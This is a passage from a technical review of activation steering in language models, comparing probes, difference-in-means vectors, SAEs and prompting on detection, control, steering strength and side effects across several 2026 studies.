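In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than almost every other method. Wattenberg and Viégas had already named this kind of mismatch the "predict/control discrepancy" in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). The vector that best predicts a behaviour from a model's activations may not be the one that best produces it. They didn't find this shocking in itself, because a probe can rely on anything that accompanies a concept, but they also described how it could arise even when both vectors represent the concept.

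Suppose attention adds to each token's activation t_i a transformed copy of the previous token's activation:

t′_i = t_i + A·t_(i−1)

If the matrix A changes the direction of vectors, the concept of coffee has two directions, v for "this token is about coffee" and Av for "the previous token was about coffee". Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echoes.

Let v be (1, 0), and let A make a quarter turn, so that Av is (0, 1). Someone trains a probe on the token that follows each mention of coffee, which is often a word like "and". The probe learns the direction (0, 1) and detects coffee perfectly. Suppose the next word depends on a score that the later layers compute as three times the first coordinate plus the second. Adding (0, 1) raises the score by 1, while adding (1, 0) raises it by 3. The vector of length 1 that raises the score most is a mixture of the two, about (0.95, 0.32), which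 raises it by about 3.16.

Wattenberg and Viégas use toxic language as their example and call the analysis speculative. If echoes are common, an SAE would list v and Av as separate features, and a user would have to experiment to find the combination that steers. Echoes might also explain why Bhalla and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions that all made a model write about coffee, although nobody has tested this.

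### Detectors that cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described a simpler cause in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Brain researchers often trained a classifier on many measurement channels and took large weights to show where in the brain a process occurs. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

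Their simplest example works equally well for a language model. Let an activation consist of two numbers:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

In a two-dimensional example, the activations are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is 1 for texts about coffee and −1 for other texts, and n is unrelated noise that averages zero in both groups. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so it detects coffee perfectly. x₂ contains no information about coffee, but the probe weights it as heavily as x₁ because subtracting it cancels the noise. The average activation is (1, 0) for texts about coffee and (−1, 0) for the others, so the difference in means is (2, 0).

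Suppose the model's output depends only on x₁ + x₂ in the later layers. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), changes this sum by 1 − 1 = 0, so it has no effect on the output at any strength, even though the probe detects the concept perfectly. Adding the difference in means changes the sum by 2.

If the later layers instead read x₁ − x₂, both vectors change the result by 2. If they read only x₂, adding the difference in means has no effect. In general, if the later layers compute r·x, adding v changes the result by r·v. The formulas for probes and for the difference in means both leave out r, so neither method is guaranteed to steer the model.

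Adding the difference in means changes the result by r·μ₊ − r·μ₋, which is exactly the average difference in the result between texts with the concept and texts without it. So if the later layers already respond to the concept, adding the difference in means reproduces that response, whereas adding a probe's direction may not. This is only roughly true in real models, because their layers aren't linear.

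Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weights a filter and the direction in which the concept shifts the data a pattern. They convert the filter into the pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together. If s and n both have a variance of 1, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σ·(1, −1) = (1, 0), which is the direction of the difference in means. *Navigating Neural Space*, a 2022 paper, simulated a similar example and rotated the noise. The pattern stayed on the true concept direction, while the classifier's weights turned away from it.

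*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the same distinction between filters and patterns to neural networks. It shows that when two groups are the same size, the pattern always has the same direction as the difference between their means, though its length may differ. In an SAE, the study treats the encoder as a filter for detecting a concept and the decoder as a pattern for specifying it.

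In real language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes (25 tasks at three layers in each of two models). The median cosine similarity between weights and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference in means had almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99.

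Fel and colleagues also tested which direction a model relies on, using an image classifier. They trained it to tell land birds from water birds on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, and penalised it for responding to a "background" direction. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was above 94 per cent when that direction was the difference in means, but only 61 to 63 per cent when it was the direction that best separated the two backgrounds. In the second case, the classifier could presumably still use the background through directions that the penalty missed. The result shows that the best detector can miss much of what a model uses, although it is evidence about training rather than steering.

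How far a probe's direction is from the difference in means also depends on how the probe is trained. A heavier penalty on large weights brings a logistic probe's direction closer to the difference in means, and with balanced classes the two directions converge as the penalty grows. Differences in training may partly explain why probes steered much worse than difference in means in Wu and colleagues' benchmark but about equally well in Cai and colleagues' tests of format rules.

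### Invented places

Noise can explain why a probe steers worse than a difference in means, but not why a difference in means sometimes fails too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a case where steering with a difference in means had the opposite of the intended effect. They asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and the model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time.

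A linear probe on the activations nevertheless separated invented entities from real ones, with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. Part of the signal is in the names themselves, because the length of a name's embedding gave an accuracy of 83 per cent before any layer had run. But one attention head separated obscure real entities from well-known ones almost perfectly, so odd spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

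Galeone and colleagues tried to use this information to make the model refuse. They computed the difference in mean activations between questions about invented and real entities and added it to the model's activations, but the model then refused less often and made up more answers. They also amplified an SAE feature that was active on 88 per cent of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but even at 50 times its normal level, the feature didn't change the model's refusals.

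Measurements at layer 25 suggest why the difference in means had the wrong effect. Activations for invented entities were on average 24.9 units less far along a refusal direction than those for real ones, so the difference in means includes a component pointing away from refusal. More generally, refusing is something the model does in its answer, so a vector computed from questions that differ in whether the entity exists can be expected to reproduce the model's usual response to an invented name, which for Gemma is to make something up.

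Galeone and colleagues measured how far detection was from control by comparing two directions built from the unembedding matrix. For refusal, they averaged the columns for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". For detection, they used openings of cautious answers ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This") minus openings of confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1"). The detection direction separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they compared, and almost identical in Gemma before and after instruction training.

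They see this consistency as a sign that models learn detection and control as largely separate computations. It may have a duller explanation, because the word lists overlap. "I" and "The" have the same role in both directions, and "It" has opposite roles. If all the columns were equally long and at right angles to one another, the shared words alone would give a cosine of

(0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

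The difference in means is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a choice of words. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, close to the value expected for two unrelated directions.

Galeone and colleagues then turned the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal:

d = cos 15°·d_detect + sin 15°·d_refuse

Here d_refuse is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to d_detect. The combined direction gives d_detect a weight of 0.97 and d_refuse a weight of 0.26. They added it at layers 20 to 25 with a strength of 15 and tested it on new questions, some about obviously made-up names, like Karvistan, and others about plausible ones, like the Treaty of Valmora.

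| Questions | No steering | Rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 obvious inventions: refused | 40% | 73% |
| 30 subtle inventions: refused | 13% | 60% |
| 55 real entities: false positives | 0 | 1 |

The improvement is large, with only one false positive in 55, but the rotation may not be the cause. This test did not try the unrotated direction. In an earlier test on 20 easier inventions, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated detection direction and 18 with the 15-degree rotation. A difference of one question is too small to show that the rotation helped. The detection direction probably steers somewhat without rotation because it consists of words like "Unfortunately", which often begin a refusal.

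For output format, by contrast, the same direction worked for both detection and control. When asked for JSON, Gemma always wrapped it in the backticks that mark a block of code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the unembedding column for the backticks from the column for an opening brace. Adding the resulting vector at a strength of 3.5 removed the backticks from every answer and left the JSON valid, while none of 100 random directions affected the backticks. Used as a detector, the vector also separated activations that led to backticks from those that didn't.

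This is about as easy as steering can get, because the detector only has to detect which token comes next and the edit only has to change that token. Even here, the difference in mean activations with and without the backticks was nearly orthogonal to the vector that worked for both detection and steering.

### Predicting what will steer

Galeone and colleagues warn that the cosine between a detection direction and a control direction doesn't show in advance whether a concept can be steered. When they computed the detection direction from activations, the cosine was near chance level both for format, which was easy to steer, and for invented entities. Models with similar cosines also behaved very differently. Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about invented entities, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused about 40 per cent.

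One reason is that different directions can detect the same concept. The two detectors for invented entities, one from activations and the other from the unembedding matrix, both worked almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. The effect of steering also depends on its strength, which a cosine doesn't measure. At a strength of 15, steering along a direction with a cosine of 0.12 to the refusal direction still moves the activation 1.8 units towards refusal. For format, the model switched from always using backticks to never using them between 2.5 and 3.5 units.

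The logit-lens measure that Billa used to find good layers for steering also predicts which concepts can be steered. It is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the right answer first at a given layer. Billa tested it on 24 concept families, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. When a family's peak on this measure was higher, a difference-in-means vector tended to raise the target answer's probability more, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

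The accuracy of ordinary probes did not help in choosing which layer to steer. Probes were right more than 93 per cent of the time at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the answer's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer chosen with the lens.

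According to Billa, steering works if the unembedding matrix turns the added vector into a high score for the target token. The vector for continents gave its target the third-highest score in the vocabulary and raised its probability by 0.20. With the vector for odd and even numbers, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the target, and steering had almost no effect. The lens had given the right answer for 27 per cent of the odd-and-even prompts, so its results don't always predict whether steering will work.

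These results are compatible with Galeone and colleagues' warning because the two measures have different starting points. The cosine compares one of many possible detectors with one control direction. The lens starts from the unembedding columns, which directly control the next token at the end of the network, and tests whether they also detect the right answer in earlier activations. Galeone and colleagues propose much the same test, arguing that what matters is whether the direction that steers also detects. Their format direction detected almost perfectly, while their refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. They compared just two behaviours, so their proposal is more a hypothesis than a finding.

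The outcomes also differ. Billa measured the probability of a single next token, which the unembedding matrix computes, so a lens reading from a late layer is already close to the outcome. A refusal is a whole answer that can begin in many ways, so no single column of that matrix represents it. Billa also tested refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, using a related measure of how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts at each layer. This measure correlated strongly with the effect of steering (0.945), so the approach may extend beyond single tokens.

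The correlations across concept families are inflated by the many families in which the lens never finds the answer and steering never works. Among families with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, and 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three models, with at most 14 families each. An earlier comparison of families with different formats and numbers of answers gave a correlation of only 0.18. The lens seems good at ruling out concepts that won't steer, but less reliable at ranking the rest.

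Measures that ignore the output can also help predict whether steering will be reliable. Braun's two predictors, for example, use only activations. Braun also found that variation in the length of the pair differences was not the main cause of failure.

### Missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing activations could correct mistakes with serious consequences. They gave models 400 short clinical cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B recommended urgent action for 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent), but linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of up to 0.982.

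In the study by Basu and colleagues, the probe was right in 96 per cent of cases and the model's answers were right in 70 per cent. They report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal information and its output, but they calculated this by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC. These are different measures, so accuracy is a fairer comparison.

Even the smaller gap is partly due to scoring. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent ones such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version of the program found warnings for 105 hazards, or 73 per cent, so about half of the answers first scored as misses may have been adequate but worded differently.

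The probe may have been detecting who wrote each case as well as whether it was hazardous. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Labelling every physician-written case as hazardous and the rest as harmless would therefore be right 80 per cent of the time. The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, which suggests that much of the signal was in the wording.

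Basu and colleagues tried to correct the misses without disrupting the hits. They edited Qwen with steering vectors and an SAE, and edited the built-in concepts of Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' concept bottleneck model:

| Edit | Misses corrected | Hits disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
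| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

They conclude that steering a model's activations as it runs may have fundamental limitations. The study is too weak a test to support or refute this.

The steering vector was the average activation on hits minus the average on misses, so it was based on the model's responses rather than on whether a case was hazardous. Its cosine with the hazard direction was 0.50. At strength 10 it corrected almost five times as many cases as it disrupted, but Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same 144 cases on which they tested it. They also report the effect of steering only for hazards, so a vector that made Qwen more likely to flag a hazard for every patient, including healthy ones, would look just as good. They had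 no random control at strength 10, although at strength 5 a random vector corrected 3 misses and disrupted 9 hits.

The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Belrose and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tokens to train a tuned lens, a much simpler tool. On average, 1,455 of the SAE's features were active on each token, so it was hardly sparse, and changing 20 features may have made little difference. Basu and colleagues picked those 20 for their association with hazards, although Arad and colleagues had found that what activates a feature is a poor guide to how steering with it changes the output.

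None of the 144 outcomes changed, which is also odd because a small random push at a later layer changed 14. Basu and colleagues suggest that the later layers compensated for the edit, but an edit that was too small to matter or never took effect would explain the result equally well.

In Steerling, editing hazard concepts did no better than editing random ones (p = 0.84). Raising the hazard concepts to levels typical of correct answers corrected 19 misses but disrupted 24 hits, and setting them to zero worked about as well. Nearly all concept values were below 0.01 before editing, and those of the chosen concepts hardly differed between hits and misses. Steerling was also close to guessing before any edit, flagging 35 per cent of the hazards and 30 per cent of the harmless cases. A model that can barely do a task may have no hidden ability for an edit to bring out.

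Basu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to watch for drug interactions, allergic reactions and other signs of urgency. They tested it only on Steerling, show the result in a chart without giving the number, and leave it out of their main comparison. Because they didn't test it on Qwen, where probes had suggested the large gap, the study can't show whether the prompt would have corrected more of Qwen's misses than steering did.

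## What steering does to the rest of the model's output

Steering with a vector that controls a concept can still make the answer worse. As the steering strength rises, the concept first becomes more prominent. Then the answer drifts away from the request, the sentences become incoherent, and eventually the model repeats a few words. How well a vector seems to steer therefore depends on the strength the testers chose and what they measured besides the concept.

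### Why more strength stops helping

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this pattern with a simplified model that turns an activation straight into token scores, with no layers in between. They steer with a difference in means, v. For each token z, M(z) is its average log probability in contexts with the concept minus its average log probability in contexts without it. Adding αv multiplies the token's probability by e^(αM(z)), and the softmax function then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

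p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

Suppose the next token can only be "the", "cup" or "coffee", with M values of 0, 2 and 3:

| Strength α | "the" | "cup" | "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

At a strength of 1, both coffee words are more likely than before, and "the" is still likely enough to appear where it is grammatically required. At 2, "the" has almost no probability left. At higher strengths even "cup" becomes less likely, because "coffee" has a higher M and takes probability from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as strength increases, and that only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely.

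A real transformer also rescales its last activation before computing scores. If α is very large, the original activation is negligible next to αv, so the scores approach those that v alone would produce, whatever the prompt was. The model then draws every token from nearly the same distribution, which would explain the repetition. In tests on eleven language models, a few tokens dominated the output at high strength. When the concept was joy, these tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Sometimes a punctuation mark dominated instead, and the concept became less frequent again.

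The theory also suggests why a small push raises the model's average loss on ordinary text only slightly. Near α = 0, the loss grows by about ½·Var(M)·α², where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the model would otherwise produce. In the example the variance is about 0.41, so a strength of 0.1 adds about 0.002 to the loss and 0.2 adds about 0.008. Doubling the strength quadruples the added loss, while the concept's probability grows roughly in proportion to the strength.

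Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always lowers overall performance. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the model has learned its training data perfectly, and may not hold for every test. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes slightly improved Gemma 2 2B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain.

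### Running a strength sweep

To find a usable strength, a tester runs the same prompts at a range of strengths, starting from zero, and rates each answer for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, published such sweeps for 100 concepts. These are their results for difference in means on Qwen 2.5 3B. Both columns run from 0 to 2, and the second is the harmonic mean of relevance and fluency:

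| Strength | Concept | Relevance and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 1.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 1.19 | 1.70 |

The best strength depends on the rule for choosing it. The concept rating alone is highest at 2, where the average fluency rating was only 0.40. Combining the two columns as in the overall steering score gives the highest value at 1, about 1.0, compared with 0.93 at 1.5 and 0.57 at 2. Combining averages overstates the true scores, but is good enough for a rough comparison. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest ruling out strengths at which the output has clearly degenerated, then choosing the one that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. With a limit of 10 per cent, that strength is 0.8 here.

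The concept rating can also mislead when read alone. On Pythia 2.8B, it kept rising to 1.11 while the other score fell to 0.03, so the judge was still detecting the concept in text that was no longer readable. On SmolLM3 3B, it peaked at 0.92 and then fell back to 0.27, about where it had started.

The trade-off is easier to see in a plot with the concept rating on the horizontal axis and instruction following on the vertical axis. Each method is a curve with one point per strength, except a prompt, which is a single point. One method is better than another over the range where its curve is higher. A second plot with fluency on the vertical axis is also useful, because either fluency or instruction following can get worse without the other.

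The reported score should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the steering strength, because the strength that scores best on a few prompts does so partly by luck. Yang and colleagues chose strengths using their evaluation prompts and acknowledge that this makes their results somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because they chose a single strength for each method across hundreds of concepts.

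Choosing a steering strength for each concept by testing 14 strengths on ten instructions, as in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, takes 140 answers per concept, or 70,000 for 500 concepts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* avoids this search by learning the strength during training. On Gemma 2 2B, a vector trained this way scored 0.736 overall, compared with 0.663 for one whose strength was chosen afterwards. The learning rates still need tuning, but only once for each layer of a model.

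### Why perplexity misleads

Bhalla and colleagues left perplexity out of their main results because repetitive text can get a good score. A small calculation shows how good. The perplexity of a text is

exp(−average log probability per token)

If each token of an ordinary sentence has a probability of about 0.1, the sentence's perplexity is about 10. When "coffee" is repeated thirty times, the first three repetitions might each have a probability of 0.001, but once the pattern is clear, the other 27 might each have a probability of 0.95. The perplexity is then about 2.1, which is a better score than the ordinary sentence gets, even though the text is worse.

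This doesn't always happen. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2 to score steered text and found that perplexity and repetition both rose sharply at high steering strengths. Steered text can be disjointed as well as repetitive, and disjointed text has a high perplexity. A tester can't know in advance which fault will dominate. The paper also reports the share of three- and four-word sequences that recur, which detects repetition like the thirty coffees.

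Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the same formula, but they measure the steered model's loss when it predicts ordinary text that someone else wrote. Repetition can't improve that score, because the text is fixed.

### Comparing methods at equal strength

The way a tester equalises strength can reverse a ranking. In the sweeps by Castillo and colleagues, a linear probe at a strength of 2 left Qwen's concept rating at 0.29, the same as without steering. The probe still had a higher combined score than difference in means, about 0.66 to 0.57, because it did no damage. At each method's best strength, difference in means was ahead by about 1.0 to 0.74. The probe's best score may be higher than that, since it was still improving at a strength of 6, where the sweep stopped.

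Bhalla and colleagues matched edits by their length relative to the activation. Another option is to match them by how much they change the model's output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two options in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They kept the SAE and the chosen features fixed and varied only how they calculated the features' values, using either the SAE's own encoder or a least-squares fit. They then transferred the features between a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, in either direction, to see whether the model switched between "is" and "are".

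On 304 new test cases with Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's edit switched the answer in 175. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the other edit to the same length, it failed to switch the answer in 11 of those 175 cases and switched it in one case where the encoder's edit had not. When they scaled it to change the output by the same amount, measured by KL divergence, the two edits led to the same decision in all 304 cases. So whether the two sets of feature values seem equivalent depends partly on how the edits are scaled.

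Matching the edit's length separately at every token can give closer agreement than matching the output. In 24 cases about "himself" and "herself" on Gemma 2 2B, the average difference in effect was 0.012 with per-token matching, compared with 0.047 for matching the output and 0.085 for matching total length. Matching the output also requires the model's answer to the case being tested, so it is useful for diagnosis but can't set the strength in advance. The same problem arises when comparing whole steering methods, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do, and it is probably worse there because the directions differ more.

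### Auto Steer and lost accuracy

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steered model still gets its facts right, which ratings of relevance and fluency don't measure. It used Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and sets values for those features.

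They tried 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or misleading, on 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects. The models had to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence out of 5:

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
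| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but its accuracy was 19.9 points lower on the small model and 13.5 points lower on the large one. The losses varied widely between behaviours. Academic questions already elicit a professional or analytical tone, so steering towards one had little to change. The largest losses came with behaviours that don't suit an exam. On the 8B model, accuracy fell to 32.2 per cent when Auto Steer made the model humorous, and to 24.7 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give, when it was meant to make the model educational. Some of the loss came from formatting errors, because answers without the required answer tag counted as wrong.

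Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance, but their prompts barely changed the model's behaviour. They raised the behaviour rating by 0.20 on the small model and by 0.02 on the large one, so we would expect them to have little effect on accuracy. A fair comparison would need a prompt that changes behaviour as much as Auto Steer does, or a weaker setting of Auto Steer. The study tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that a lower strength might do less harm. The results are still a good reason not to trust the default.

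### Eleven side effects

Yang and colleagues ran full sweeps for most of the 23 methods they tested on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and measured eleven side effects. Two are the usual ratings for relevance and fluency. Four test language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow checkable instructions. The other five are two measures of social bias, a test of truthfulness, and the rates at which the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. The researchers divide each loss by the range of its scale and average the eleven results, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range.

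For most methods, they give exact losses only for relevance and fluency. These are the results on the 9B model for 50 concepts with English prompts, in points on a scale from 0 to 2, at the strength with the best overall score:

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
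| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| PSR, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

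Prompts written for each concept did by far the least harm for their effect. Among the activation edits, the all-layer PSR model, which varies the steering strength by token, came closest. Difference in means lowered relevance almost as much as it raised the concept's presence. But the fixed prompt, which instructed the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense, lowered relevance more than PSR did for about the same gain in the concept's presence.

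On the 9B model, the all-layer PSR model had a composite side effect of 0.12. Losses in relevance and fluency account for only about a tenth of that. The overall steering score of Wu and colleagues uses just those two ratings, so it would leave out most of the harm.

Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures, to check whether prompting's lead depends on counting them equally. With at least 99.8 per cent of these sets, no other method had both a stronger concept and a smaller composite side effect than prompting. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 per cent on the 2B model and 92 per cent on the 9B. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a better method than prompting.

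Yang and colleagues' design may favour prompts because it rated the concept on everyday instructions but tested knowledge and mathematics on separate questions. A prompted model could keep its accuracy on those questions by ignoring the concept, and the tests would not detect this. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* measured both the concept and accuracy on the same arithmetic problems, and prompting still performed much better.

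### Steering fewer tokens

If steering every token damages the output, steering fewer tokens might help. Eshraghi and colleagues steered each token with probability p, using a direction that combined ten SAE features. They used the strength that had worked best when they steered every token.

Steering half the tokens (p = 0.5) on Llama 3.1 8B kept over 95 per cent of the full reduction in toxic language. Adding an emotion required steering more tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, when the share of steered tokens dropped from 90 to 50 per cent, the reduction in toxicity shrank only from 0.263 to 0.237, but the increase in the probability of fear fell from 0.251 to 0.108.

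Perplexity and repetition both fell as the steering frequency p fell, but weaker steering at every token would lower them too. Showing that skipping tokens is better than lowering the strength would require comparing the two at the same effect on behaviour. Eshraghi and colleagues held the strength fixed in their main comparison, and they describe strength and frequency as substitutes because the best strength rises as p falls.

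Eshraghi and colleagues also used three safeguards throughout: restoring each activation to its original length, limiting its projection onto the direction, and penalising repeated words. In a separate test, these lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third. They say the safeguards don't weaken the steering, but the first two change the edited activation, so part of the improvement could come from weaker steering.

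*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* steers the model only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Attention carries the effect into the answer, but the model writes the answer without further steering. This should matter most for long answers. If steering had a 1 per cent chance of ruining a calculation at each token, only 13 per cent of 200-token solutions would be unaffected.

The results on arithmetic problems fit that reasoning. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, then the overall steering score on the same problems:

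| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 / – | 93.0 / – | 97.0 / – |
| Prompt | 61.0 / 1.03 | 88.6 / 1.33 | 93.4 / 1.47 |
| Vector, every token | 10.7 / 0.66 | 8.6 / 0.64 | 6.6 / 0.75 |
| Vector, four prompt tokens | 50.5 / 0.36 | 68.4 / 0.49 | 78.2 / 1.04 |

Steering every token left the models almost unable to do arithmetic, while steering only four prompt tokens preserved most of that ability. However, steering only four tokens also lowered the steering score on the two Gemma models. These prompts were about a thousand tokens long, and four edited tokens seem to have had less influence over them. For short everyday instructions, prompt-only vectors scored slightly higher than ordinary ones on all three models.

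Steering only the prompt is also less effective than steering every token when a user tells the model to avoid the concept. It requires training a separate vector, because the best directions for the two kinds of edit differ.

Castillo and colleagues trained a new model, Mancelle-3B, from scratch with a separate input for concepts, which the model uses as it generates text and which the text cannot alter. Doubling the strength on that input from 3 to 6 raised the concept rating from 0.37 to 1.31, while the score for relevance and fluency fell only from 1.30 to 1.19, so large gains in the concept don't have to ruin the text. But without steering, Mancelle scored lower on relevance and fluency than Qwen 2.5 3B (1.33 against 1.77), and an ordinary prompt gave Qwen a concept rating of 1.19 with a relevance and fluency score of 1.70.

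## Choosing a method: data, computing cost, access and purpose

Someone who can only send text to a model through a company's interface can prompt it but can't use the other methods, because those need the model's activations and usually its weights. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often justify interpretability by the dangers of the most powerful models, but that companies often keep the weights of those models private.

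For a model with public weights, the methods need very different amounts of preparation:

| Method | Concepts and labels | Data and computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description of the concept | None | Text only |
| Logit lens | None | None | Weights |
| Tuned lens | None | About 66 million tokens, or a public lens | Weights |
| Probe or difference in means | One concept, with about 50 to 200 pairs of examples | Minutes on one GPU | Activations; steering also requires editing them |
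| Supervised dictionary | A list of concepts, with 144 examples each | Under $0.01 per concept for the examples, plus training | Weights |
| New SAE | Labels for thousands of features, after training | 4 to 16 billion tokens in Gemma Scope | Weights |
| Public SAE | Existing labels to check, or new ones to make | No training; one large GPU to run it with a 9B model | Weights |

Bhalla and colleagues say supervised dictionaries need significant data and computing, while Wu and colleagues stress that theirs cost less than SAEs. Both can be right, because the total cost depends on the number of concepts. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example. One direction needs only 144 examples, but a dictionary of 16,000 concepts needs more than a million. The amount of computing also depends on the training method. A difference in means only requires running the model on the examples, whereas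 ReFT-r1 also requires computing gradients through it.

Testing a steering vector can take as much text as making one. To find the best steering strength for each concept, Wu and colleagues generate 140 answers of up to 128 tokens each. These can total nearly 18,000 tokens, and a judging model has to give 420 ratings.

A probe adds very little computation if the operator is already running the model. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe needs about 3,584 multiplications per token. Asking a second model of the same size whether a concept is present takes roughly 9 billion per token. This difference matters for a service that checks every conversation, but hardly at all for a hundred test passages.

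### Building an SAE or reusing one

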